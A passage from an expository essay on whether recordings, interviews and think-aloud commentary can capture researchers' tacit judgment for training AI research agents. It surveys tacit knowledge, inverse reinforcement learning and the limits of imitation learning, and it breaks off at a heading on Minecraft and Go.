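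Collins acknowledged that this case was unusually favorable to his argument. The field was so new that the scientists had not picked up its tacit knowledge during their training, and much of the knowledge involved visible equipment. It is harder to see how a theorist's sense that an idea is promising would show in what the theorist does.

### Unsaid, bodily and collective knowledge

Collins later decided that he had been treating several kinds of tacit knowledge as one, and *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divides it into relational, somatic and collective knowledge. Relational knowledge is merely unsaid, perhaps because people are keeping it secret or don't realize that someone else needs it. Collins thinks much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind, and that people can put it into words a bit at a time.

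Somatic knowledge is a skill of the body, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins believes that science could in principle explain these skills too, even though the person who has them can't. Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in its life. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how imperfect a loaf can be depends on what other people will accept. Collins does not see how anyone could make collective knowledge explicit with present understanding, though he does not rule it out.

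All three usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. Taste in computer-based research involves little bodily skill but plenty of relational knowledge. A researcher might distrust a dataset because she once found duplicates in it, and never mention this because nobody has asked. Taste also includes collective knowledge, such as what a field accepts as a fair comparison or an interesting question.

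This division affects what data to collect. If a researcher's knowledge is merely unsaid, asking her about it may take less work than recording her for months. But with recording, neither she nor the people collecting the data have to know in advance which detail will matter, as the banister rail shows. Collective knowledge is harder to get from recordings of one person. Meetings and reviews, in which researchers correct one another, probably contain more of it.

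Collins would probably reject premise 4 as stated. In the same article, he argues that we should not describe machines as having knowledge, because they do not share our social life. But a developer mainly wants an agent to make good choices, and that doesn't depend on whether the agent knows anything in Collins's sense.

### How much experts leave out

In the 1980s, developers of expert systems found it hard to get knowledge out of experts by asking them. An expert system applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, such as "if the patient has this symptom and this test result, suspect this infection". A "knowledge engineer" obtained the rules by interviewing specialists. This was slow, and the specialists' first rules often failed on real cases and needed exceptions. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called knowledge acquisition its bottleneck.

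One response was to learn from the decisions experts made rather than the rules they stated. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared the two approaches for diagnosing soybean diseases. They got one set of rules by interviewing a plant expert and another from a program that learned from a few hundred diagnosed cases. On new cases, the program's rules ranked the correct disease first about 97% of the time, against about 72% for the expert's. This is encouraging for learning from conduct, but the task was much simpler than research. Each case came with a fixed list of the plant's features and a known diagnosis, so nobody had to work out what the expert had looked at.

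Psychologists later developed cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews for uncovering the decisions and knowledge that experts leave out. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured these omissions in surgeons teaching an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Three experts taught the procedure on video and then gave interviews. Three other surgeons also gave interviews, which the researchers used to compile a standard list of 46 steps.

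While teaching, the experts left out 71% of the items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In the interviews, they described 44% of the steps without help and 66% once the interviewer prompted them, so the prompts recovered roughly 11 of the 26 missing steps. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* similarly found that structured interviews gave a description about 70% more complete than surgeons' other accounts of inserting a shunt into an artery in the leg.

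These studies are small, and the percentages don't directly measure how much expertise is tacit. An expert who silently demonstrated an action would have been counted as omitting it, because the researchers compared only transcripts with the list. Video would recover some of those actions, but not decisions that had no visible effect. The list came from interviews, so it can't include anything that all the surgeons failed to mention.

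Some evidence suggests that recovering this knowledge improves teaching. In a meta-analysis of training studies, instruction based on cognitive task analysis had an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations over instruction based on other ways of describing the task. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee taught this way would outperform about 81% of the others. The meta-analysis covered fairly few studies, and the advantage varied a lot with the method and setting.

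Evidence about researchers is more relevant here, though there is less of it. *Experimental design and analysis strategies* (Feldon, 2007) found that people left out at least 48% of the steps they had taken when designing experiments and evaluating the results. In *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is* (Feldon, 2010), psychology researchers with different levels of expertise designed simulated experiments and analyzed the data. Their explanations of how they solved the problems were largely inaccurate, and they made inaccurate statements more often when doing more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model or assessing the situation.

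The evidence supports a weaker version of premise 1. Experts leave out a great deal when they explain their work, but good questions can recover much of it, so a lot of what looks like tacit knowledge is only unsaid. The 2010 result is the best reason to want recordings as well. More questions can fill a gap in an explanation, but noticing that an explanation is wrong takes a record of what the researcher did. Spoken commentary could be wrong in the same way, so it is unclear how far to trust it.

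### KEKADA and the notebooks of Hans Krebs

Long before language models, Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon tried to turn a record of one scientist's work into a program that could make similar choices. The scientist was Hans Krebs, who discovered in 1932 how the liver makes urea. The historian Frederic Holmes later reconstructed Krebs's route to the discovery in detail, with laboratory notebooks and interviews as evidence. *The processes of scientific discovery*, which first appeared in 1988, describes KEKADA, the program Kulkarni and Simon built from this history. They aimed to represent both the knowledge Krebs used and his rules of thumb for choosing experiments.

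KEKADA relies heavily on surprise. Kulkarni and Simon (1990), in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, explain that the program sets an expected range for each result before an experiment. For example, the expected rate at which liver tissue produces urea when given ornithine might be between 2 and 10 units. If the result is 20, KEKADA stops its current work and investigates.

KEKADA then chooses among several strategies. It can change the apparatus to make the effect larger and easier to study. It can remove one ingredient at a time to see which are necessary, or test related substances to see how general the effect is. If the process has several stages, it can look for the one that is behaving unexpectedly. It can also look for a connection with another anomaly. After each experiment, it updates its confidence in its hypotheses and chooses what to do next.

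Kulkarni and Simon took the sequence of experiments from the historical record and inferred these strategies from evidence in it. They also had to give KEKADA facts about biochemistry and a way of ranking hypotheses. Some details had to be more exact than a notebook is likely to be. For instance, KEKADA treats an effect as general once more than three related substances show it. The program could not do laboratory work, so a user entered the result of each experiment.

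With this help, KEKADA followed much the same path as Krebs from a surprising result with ornithine to the cycle of reactions that produces urea. It could also handle other problems from the history of science, including Krebs's later discovery of how the body makes glutamine. Several of its strategies involved no biochemistry, so Kulkarni and Simon had evidently extracted something more general than a list of Krebs's experiments.

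This is good evidence that some of a scientist's judgment shows in a record of the work. It also counts against the strongest form of premise 1, since Kulkarni and Simon wrote part of that judgment down as explicit rules. But they had help from a historian and from interviews, and they already knew which discovery the experiments led to. A model trained on the notebooks alone would have had a much harder task.

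Kulkarni and Simon concluded that KEKADA "would not be a good experimental scientist" in its existing form. One likely weakness is that it focuses fully on any result outside the expected range without first checking for random variation, which the best experts in TasteVal did. KEKADA also starts from a surprising result supplied by someone else, so it never makes the earlier choice of which subject to study.

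### When expert intuition deserves trust

Even if traces could transfer an expert's intuition perfectly, the intuition might be wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied how fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed that expert intuition can be trusted only when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert has learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally don't. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

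Everyday machine learning experiments meet these conditions fairly well. Researchers often get results within days, and the models in TasteVal predicted results well enough to show that those results follow some pattern. But the patterns may not last. A rule of thumb that works for small models can fail on larger ones, and a new training method can make years of experience less useful.

Choosing research problems meets the conditions much less well. Feedback is slow, as Nanda described, and a project's outcome also depends on luck, the skill of the people who did the work, and what the rest of the field did in the meantime. Researchers rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen a different project.

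Poor feedback can leave someone both ignorant and confident. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting the patients himself. Similarly, a researcher who is wrongly convinced that a method is hopeless won't try it and will advise her students not to, so she may never see the result that would change her mind.

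A model trained on this researcher's traces could learn a confident habit with little evidence behind it. The traces might still look like excellent training data, because her choices would be quick and consistent and the model could learn to predict them accurately. Imitation alone would not correct the habit. Recording more experts would help only if they made different mistakes. The earlier estimate of the benefit of pooling experts assumed that their errors were independent, but researchers who trained in the same laboratories and read the same papers may share many of their errors.

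Kahneman and Klein add that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and not others, and may not know where the boundary lies. A researcher might track down a bug by drawing on thousands of earlier bugs whose causes she eventually found, then reject a year-long project just as confidently on the basis of the four or five she has finished. A developer who wanted a model to give more weight to her judgment about the bug would need other evidence, such as her track record, to tell which of her judgments were reliable.

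## What recordings show about why an expert chose

Suppose a researcher starts a training run, watches it for twenty minutes and stops it. A recording of her screen and keystrokes would show the error curve and the keys she pressed to end the run, but it might not show why she ended it. She may have judged from the curve that the model would never improve much. Her quota of computing time may have been about to run out. Or she may stop every first run at twenty minutes out of habit, because that is usually long enough to expose a crash.

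These reasons imply different advice for a research agent. Suppose the agent later sees an equally flat error curve but has plenty of computing time left. If the researcher stopped because the curve was flat, the agent should stop its run too. If she stopped because she was short of computing time, it should let the run continue. If she stopped out of habit, her choice is no evidence about flat curves, since she would have stopped a promising run at the same point.

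The recording is consistent with all three reasons. A developer could record more of her work, ask her why she stopped, or decide that the agent doesn't need the reason.

### What detailed recordings reveal

A fuller recording often helps explain why a researcher stopped a run. If she checked her remaining quota just before stopping, the quota becomes a likelier reason. It becomes less likely if she hadn't checked it all day, though she might remember the figure from an email. Recordings of her other runs help even more. If she stopped thirty earlier runs within a minute or two of the twenty-minute mark, whatever their curves looked like, habit is the best explanation. But the habit may come from something she learned years ago and no longer thinks about, such as that runs of this size show their problems within twenty minutes.

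Fine-grained recordings also preserve attempts that people delete and forget. *A Process-oriented Dataset of Revisions during Writing* combines keystrokes and eye tracking from 65 students who wrote argumentative texts and academic abstracts. It contains 7,120 revisions, or about 110 per student, while the finished texts show only the final wording. Eye tracking records what each writer was looking at, which is probably closer to what they were thinking about than keystrokes are. But people can look at something without relying on it, and the researcher could have looked at the error curve for twenty minutes whatever her reason for stopping.

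People who try to document their own research run into the same problem. In *Reflections on Traceability for Visualization Research*, Rogers, Akbaba and colleagues (2026) describe several years of trying to let outsiders follow how they designed tools for displaying data. They collected emails, sketches, photographs and transcripts, but concluded that outsiders need "more than just a dump of numbers or a pile of screen-grabs", because the details may make sense only to the person who recorded them. They recommend that researchers annotate the material with its context and explain how the pieces led to a result. The paper is a reflection on their own projects, not a controlled test, but their records still needed annotations despite being much more varied than keystrokes.

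### Intention labels in ScholaWrite

In *SCHOLAWRITE*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) recorded the keystrokes of ten graduate students as they wrote five preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. The resulting dataset contains 61,504 logged actions, each with one of 15 labels for the writer's intention, such as generating ideas, adding a citation or making a sentence clearer.

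Two members of the research team, not the writers, assigned these labels by reading the logs and inferring what each writer was trying to do. Their agreement, measured by an F1 score, was 0.71. A perfect match scores 1, and both missed and wrong labels lower the score. The two disagreed fairly often, even though they knew the project well and could study the logs closely.

Wang and colleagues then tested how well language models could predict a writer's next intention. GPT-5 scored 0.41, while BERT and RoBERTa, two much smaller and older models, reached 0.64 after training on the dataset. Llama-8B, also much larger than those two, scored only 0.12 to 0.13, so larger models did not always do better.

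A score of 0.64 is not far below the agreement between the two annotators, so the small models may have learned much of what can be learned from these labels. But they learned to predict how an annotator would describe an edit. If both annotators misread a writer in the same way, the models would learn the misreading and be marked correct for it, because the test uses the same kind of labels.

The labels also describe types of edit and reveal little about the judgment behind them. If a student deletes a sentence about a promising result because they no longer believe the result, an annotator might reasonably label the edit as improving clarity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings miss planning that happens away from the keyboard and suggest having writers think aloud.

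### Recordings with interviews

A follow-up project at the University of Minnesota adds the researchers' own accounts. In *ScholaWrite2.0*, Le argues that current AI research assistants make shallow suggestions because they can observe what a researcher is doing but don't understand the intention or context. In a pilot study, three researchers with different levels of experience each recorded two sessions of one to two hours from an ongoing project, then reflected on their goals and challenges.

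Le describes each activity at three levels: action, strategy and goal. For the stopped run, the action is ending the run, the strategy might be to test an idea with few resources before committing more, and the goal might be to find out whether a new training method works. Only the action is directly visible on the screen. The pilot collected at most 12 hours of recordings, enough to try out the categories but far too little to show that a model trained on the recordings would give better advice.

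Minnesota NLP's *How does real science actually get done?* describes two larger projects that the same group is recruiting for. ResearchWorkflow will follow projects for 6 to 12 months, collecting keystrokes, screen video, meeting notes and documents. Participants will also give three one-hour interviews about their reasoning and decisions. Lab Workflows covers physical experiments. Participants wear a head-mounted camera and think aloud during two sessions of about an hour each, then spend half an hour discussing their actions, intentions and goals. The dataset will be used to test whether a model can predict the intention behind each action.

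Three hours of interviews can cover only a small part of a year's work. If a researcher makes one significant decision on each of 240 working days, the interviews allow 45 seconds per decision. The interviewers will have to pick a few decisions, and the researcher may have made them months earlier. The long recordings could at least help her remember what was on the screen.

### Many goals fit the same behavior

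Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied how much behavior can reveal about goals. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's or machine's goal from what it does. It represents the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation according to how desirable it is, and behavior as a policy, which gives the action for each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the rewards and finds a good policy, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for rewards that would explain it.

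Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions fit a given policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Write Q(s, a) for the total reward that someone can expect if they take action a in situation s and follow their usual policy afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. If the person always chooses optimally, then in every situation s their chosen action c must satisfy

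Q(s, c) ≥ Q(s, a) for every alternative a.

These inequalities rule out some reward functions but usually leave infinitely many. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because every Q is then zero and every choice, including the observed one, is optimal.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units have changed. Other pairs of reward functions explain someone's behavior in one environment equally well but predict different choices from each other elsewhere. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can freely choose the environments can remove this second kind of ambiguity with fairly few experiments.

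But this assumes that the person always chooses optimally, and experts make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It models a person as a goal plus a decision procedure that turns the goal into behavior. The procedure includes all of the person's biases and errors, and the observer must infer both the procedure and the goal.

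Suppose that runs like the stopped one often look flat for an hour and then start improving. The researcher might want the most accurate model possible, or just a rough answer using little compute. She might forecast the run correctly, or assume that a flat curve will stay flat.

| | Forecasts the run correctly | Assumes the curve will stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants the most accurate model** | Continues | Stops |
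| **Wants a rough answer cheaply** | Stops | Stops |

Seeing her stop the run rules out only one of the four combinations. Stopping was a good decision if she wanted an answer that used little compute and forecast the run correctly. But if she wanted accuracy and misread the curve, stopping was a mistake by her own standards, and an agent with the same goal should let the run continue.

A colleague could narrow down why an expert wants to stop a run by showing her several past runs that improved after an hour. If she then lets the run continue, she probably wants accuracy and had misread the curve. If she still stops it, she probably wants to save compute. But this inference assumes she understands the evidence and acts on it sensibly. She might want accuracy but stubbornly ignore the evidence.

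Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, without such assumptions, any goal is compatible with any behavior, because some decision procedure always connects them. In the most extreme case, a researcher who wants the worst possible model but always chooses the option that serves her goal least would behave exactly like one who wants the best model and always chooses well. Let p be a decision procedure, R a reward function and p(R) the resulting behavior. Define −p as the procedure that treats every goal as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R). The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same behavior in every environment, so no experiment can tell them apart.

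Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the goal and the procedure, and a program that reverses both is only slightly longer. One of the simplest explanations is that a person's only goal is to do exactly what she does, which makes her perfectly rational and her goal useless to anyone else. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable, and that behavior alone can't supply these.

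In practice nobody thinks that researchers are secretly trying to build bad models, and people share enough assumptions to agree that some choices are mistakes. The problem matters more in less extreme cases, where a mistake looks much like an unusual priority. A researcher who abandons projects early might be impatient, or she might know better than her colleagues what else she could do with the time.

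### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Later results show when an observer can recover a goal. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but don't always choose the best. Under that assumption, an observer can recover the rewards up to an added constant by watching someone pursue the same rewards in sufficiently different environments. In some cases, the observer can instead watch the person act with two different discount factors, which describe how much they care about later rewards compared with immediate ones. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this to two experts who pursue the same rewards in different environments.

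This suggests that recording researchers in different circumstances can be more useful than collecting more recordings. If two researchers have the same goal, but one has a deadline next week and the other has a year, comparing their choices could reveal more about their reasons than twice as many recordings of either one would. It is difficult to find two researchers with the same goal, since even the safety researchers in TASTE sometimes had different priorities.

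Systems that infer goals successfully tend to rely on strong assumptions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that infers the desires, beliefs and goals of simulated agents from their movements. It assumes that each agent chooses its goal from a fixed list and takes a nearly shortest path to it. The simulator also gives the model the correct answers during training. No such answers exist for a researcher's intentions, and researchers rarely take anything close to the shortest path to a discovery.

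Even when the correct answers are known, some inner states are much harder to infer from behavior than others. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) had a language model play characters who moved around a grid and met other characters. Each character had one of four motivations, such as gaining wealth or staying safe, and one of nine belief systems, which combined a moral outlook with an attitude to rules. They trained other models to identify both from the character's behavior. These models identified the motivation 98 to 100% of the time, but the best one identified the belief system only 34% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

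Starace and Soule had already redesigned the grid so that 81% of its squares, up from 30%, contained an encounter that tested the character's values. They attribute the difficulty to the same act fitting several beliefs. A character might help another out of kindness, to earn a favor, or to gain an ally. But some of the difficulty may come from the language model playing its roles poorly. In one case, a character assigned to be chaotic and evil turned down an offer of power over prisoners and reported the abuse. The 34% therefore reflects how faithfully the model played its roles as well as how much behavior can reveal.

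If research is similar, recordings may make it easy to see that an expert is trying to save computing time, but much harder to see why she believes one experiment is worth more computing time than another. Those beliefs are a large part of research taste.

### Explanations given afterwards

Asking the researcher why she stopped the run may not reveal the real reason. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their best-known study, passersby judged which of several pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

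Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices using general ideas about what plausibly causes such choices. People know that shoppers care about fabric, so they mention the fabric. If this is right, the researcher might cite the error curve because a flat curve is an accepted reason for stopping a run. A colleague watching the recording could have guessed the same reason, so the researcher's explanation would add little to the recording.

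People can also sincerely explain choices they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, handed people the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Many people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons anyway. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared the wording of these explanations with that of explanations for real choices and found very few differences. A developer therefore can't tell from how an explanation sounds whether it describes the real reason.

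These experiments don't show that all explanations are worthless. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptical interpretations of the stockings study misjudge what introspection should reveal. A reanalysis of a related study by Nisbett and a colleague also found that participants had some access to their own reasoning. The stockings were also identical, so there was no good reason to choose one over another. By contrast, a researcher who stops a run because her quota will expire in five minutes has thought about the quota and can probably report that reason correctly.

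Explanations given afterwards are therefore likely to be more reliable about explicit considerations, such as deadlines and budgets, than about quick impressions. Feldon's finding that psychologists described their own problem solving inaccurately, especially its more abstract parts, supports this. Unfortunately, explicit considerations are also easier to recover from other records, and quick impressions are the part of taste that recordings were supposed to capture.

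### Commentary given during the work

Herbert Simon, who also worked on KEKADA, and his fellow psychologist Anders Ericsson defended a narrower use of people's accounts. They distinguished thinking aloud, in which people say whatever is already passing through their minds as they work, from explaining, which requires them to retrieve or construct extra information, such as a reason. They argued that thinking aloud gives an accurate though incomplete account of a person's thoughts, while asking for explanations can change those thoughts.

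For example, the researcher might mutter "still flat, same as ten minutes ago, kill it", which is good evidence that she was paying attention to the curve at the time. The remark contains no general principle that an agent could apply elsewhere. If an interviewer asks her a month later why she stopped the run, she might answer that the learning rate was too high and she didn't want to waste the quota. That answer does contain a general principle, but she may have worked out both reasons only after stopping the run.

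Thinking aloud might change how well people perform. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined the results of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Plain thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), although it can slow people down. Asking people to describe or explain what they were doing improved their performance.

That improvement is a problem for a psychologist studying normal thought, because the instruction has changed what is being measured. A developer collecting training examples might welcome it, since the aim is to record good decisions. But explaining could improve some decisions and spoil others. In a 1991 study, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate strawberry jams. Students who first analyzed their reasons agreed less with trained tasters than students who simply tasted the jams. Wilson and Schooler suggested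 that analyzing reasons draws people toward considerations that are easy to put into words. A researcher who has to justify each choice may similarly favor experiments that are easy to defend.

The reassuring result for plain thinking aloud has exceptions. In some experiments, thinking aloud made people worse at recognizing faces and at solving puzzles that require a sudden insight. Most tasks psychologists have studied are also much shorter and more clearly defined than research. Noticing that an error curve looks wrong may be more like recognizing a face than solving an arithmetic problem, so a project that records commentary should also record some silent sessions and compare the decisions.

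Commentary can miss habits, because people only report thoughts they notice. If the researcher stops her runs at twenty minutes without thinking about it, she won't mention it. Her silence is weak evidence of a habit, since she may also have been concentrating too hard to talk.

Much existing research commentary is closer to explanation than to thinking aloud. Neel Nanda narrated his filmed research for an audience, and a researcher who gives a coding agent a reason is usually trying to get it to do something. Both may be useful training material, but a dataset should keep them separate from unprompted commentary and record whether each remark came before, during or after the choice. Lab Workflows collects both think-aloud narration and interviews, so its data could show how often the two agree. ResearchWorkflow plans interviews but no narration, so its researchers will explain their choices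 mainly from memory.

### When predicting the choice is enough

A developer might reply that an agent doesn't need the researcher's reasons if it can predict what she would do in enough different situations, because it can then do the same. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 paper *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showed that something like this can work. Its algorithm performs nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never discover that function.

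The algorithm requires a list of the features of a situation that could matter. For a driver, these might be speed, distance from other cars and choice of lane. For training runs, they could include final accuracy and computing time. If the reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, a learner that matches the expert's average on every feature gets the same total reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. This guarantee covers only the task the expert demonstrated, and it fails if the list omits something the expert cares about. A complete list would be much harder to write for research, where the value of a run may depend on whether it changes a colleague's mind.

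An agent that matches an expert in familiar cases can still differ from the expert in new ones. In a small simulated task from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), about 40% of the reward functions that reproduced the experts' behavior generalized poorly to new tasks.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind worked out when observed behavior is enough to predict an agent's choices in a new environment. They give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B and knows how well each works for its usual patients. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who take another drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level. Two explanations of how the disease works can fit all the earlier data perfectly. Under one, treatment B would succeed for 80% of the new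 patients and treatment A for 20%. Under the other, treatment A would succeed for 80% and treatment B for 40%. An observer who has seen only the AI's earlier work can't tell which explanation it is using, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

The theorems concern AI systems, but the reasoning also applies to a human expert whom a model observes, as long as she correctly understands what her choices do in familiar settings and picks the best one by her own standards. When an observer knows exactly what has changed, it can sometimes rule out some of the expert's options, especially if the new condition was already common in the earlier data. Observing her in several environments can make the predictions more precise. But if the observer knows only that something has changed, past behavior can't rule out any option. Fast-moving research fields produce many changes that nobody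 can describe in advance, such as a new training method that makes error curves behave differently.

So the reply holds when the agent's new situations resemble the recorded ones and the things that might have mattered varied across the recordings. Suppose the researcher's decision to stop a run could depend on three yes-or-no facts: whether the curve is flat, whether the quota is nearly gone, and whether twenty minutes have passed. If her quota was nearly gone throughout the recordings, only four of the eight possible combinations can appear. A model could then predict every recorded choice without learning whether the quota mattered, and it would fail only when given a larger quota. Ten such facts have 1,024 combinations, although a model needs far fewer examples if each fact has the same effect regardless of the others. The record also has to include the facts, since a model can't learn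 to respond to information missing from its data.

Predicting an expert's choices is also enough only when those choices are worth copying. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper can predict behavior perfectly but still doesn't know which choices are mistakes.

Developers could fill in the missing combinations by showing the researcher the same error curve with an unlimited quota and asking whether she would still stop the run, then changing the curve and asking again. Because she gives a choice rather than a reason, this avoids much of the problem that Nisbett and Wilson identified. It also takes minutes, while months of recording might never include the right comparison. But she would be deciding about an imaginary run, with no quota of her own at stake, and might choose differently in real work.

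## Imitation learning from expert traces

The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioral cloning, is almost the same procedure as pretraining a language model. It works well while the agent stays in situations like those the expert recorded, but an agent working alone soon ends up in different ones.

### From a trace to training examples

A developer first cuts the trace into pairs, each consisting of a situation and the action the expert took in it. For the researcher who restarted her run with a lower learning rate, one pair might look like this:

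| Situation (what the model reads) | Action (what it learns to predict) |
|---|---|
| Goal: a small model that predicts text accurately. Code so far. Learning rate 0.01. Error 3.41 after 2,000 steps, 3.40 after 3,000, 3.41 after 4,000. Five hours of computing time left. | Stop the run and restart it with a learning rate of 0.001. |

The next pair would have the same history plus the restart and its first results, followed by whatever she did then.

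Write s_t for the situation at step t, a_t for the expert's action, and π(a_t | s_t) for the probability the model gives to that action. Training adjusts the model to maximize the sum, over every step of every trace, of

log π(a_t | s_t).

Suppose the model at first gives the restart a probability of 0.05, which has a logarithm of about −3.0. Raising the probability to 0.5 increases the sum by 2.3, while going from 0.5 to 0.95 adds only another 0.6. The sum therefore increases most when the model raises the probability of expert actions it had considered unlikely. When the action is text, its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, as in pretraining.

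This formula doesn't account for whether an action was good. It also gives every action equal weight, so the developer has to decide how finely to divide the trace into actions. A day at the keyboard can contain tens of thousands of key presses and only a few decisions like the restart. A model trained on key presses would mostly learn to finish words. Dividing the trace into decisions avoids this, but someone then has to determine where each decision starts and ends.

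### Errors that compound

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and a task takes 100 steps. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But the agent makes only one mistake per task on average, and it can still succeed if it corrects its mistakes.

But a mistake can put the agent in a situation none of the experts faced. For example, it might accidentally train on the test data. If the experts never did this, their traces contain no example of how to notice it and recover. The 1% error rate applied to the experts' situations, and the rate in this new one could be much higher. If the agent gets every step wrong after its first mistake, it will get about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average, instead of one.

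Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on how bad this can get, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let ε be the agent's error rate in the situations the expert visits, T the number of steps, and J the total cost of a task in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

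With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, T²ε is 100, so the bound allows for an agent that gets every step wrong and guarantees nothing. The T² matters most for long tasks. An agent that has a 0.1% chance of making its first error at each step, and never recovers from it, gets on average about 5 steps wrong in a 100-step task but about 19 in a 200-step task.

This is a worst case. Language models are trained on many accounts of people fixing mistakes, and an agent often learns from an error message that something is wrong. But training on the test data produces an unusually good score and no error message.

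Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, is to ask the expert about situations the learner gets into. The developer trains a first model on the expert's traces and lets it attempt the task. The expert then gives the action she would take in each situation the model reached. The developer adds these answers to the data, trains a new model on everything collected so far, and repeats. With enough rounds, the model's shortfall relative to the expert grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If she can usually repair the damage in a few steps, u is small and doubling the length of the task only doubles the shortfall.

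This is practical in a racing game, where an expert can see at a glance which way to steer. In research, an expert might have to read hundreds of steps of somebody else's project before saying what to do next. However, session logs already contain some feedback of this kind, because a researcher who interrupts a coding agent is responding to a situation the agent reached. Such logs should help more with compounding error than recordings of the same researcher working alone, although the agent in the log may make different mistakes from the one in training.

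Even solo recordings have an advantage over papers here, because experts make mistakes too, and a recording includes how they noticed them and what they did about them.

### Hidden context and misleading cues

Suppose a colleague tells a researcher at lunch that her dataset is full of duplicates, and she switches to another one that afternoon. The conversation is hidden context, meaning information that shaped her choice but is missing from the record. Because the record shows the switch but not its cause, a model trained to imitate her may learn that researchers occasionally switch datasets for no reason, or it may connect the switch with something irrelevant on her screen.

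A model can also learn to rely on the wrong cue even when the right one is in its input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict braking very accurately from the light, so it may never learn to brake for pedestrians. When the model drives by itself, the light stays off because nobody has braked, so the model doesn't brake.

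The same thing could easily happen with research traces. If the researcher types "dropping this idea" in her notes just before she cancels a run, a model could predict her cancellations from the notes without learning anything about error curves. When it works alone, without her notes, it might never cancel a run.

De Haan and colleagues tested this in several simulated tasks, including the video game Pong. They trained two identical networks on the same expert play, but one network's input also included a small on-screen symbol showing the expert's previous action. That network predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better but scored lower when it played. They also report another team's driving simulation, in which a model given the car's past path predicted the expert better than a model without it. But when the first model drove, it had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 compared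 with 3.4) and covered about half the distance.

The previous action is a particularly common false cue. People tend to keep doing what they were just doing, so an imitator can predict well by repeating the last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Keystroke-level data is probably especially prone to it, since a person who has just scrolled down a page will usually scroll again.

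A developer therefore can't tell how good an imitator is from how well it predicts unseen traces. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on many different subsets of its inputs, then searched for the subset that reflected the expert's real reasons. They either compared the network's scores when it attempted the task with different subsets, or asked the expert what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions. A store of recordings contains neither those scores nor the expert's answers. Recording more of the expert's surroundings only partly helps, because it captures some of the hidden context but also adds more false cues.

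### Demonstrations in Minecraft and Go

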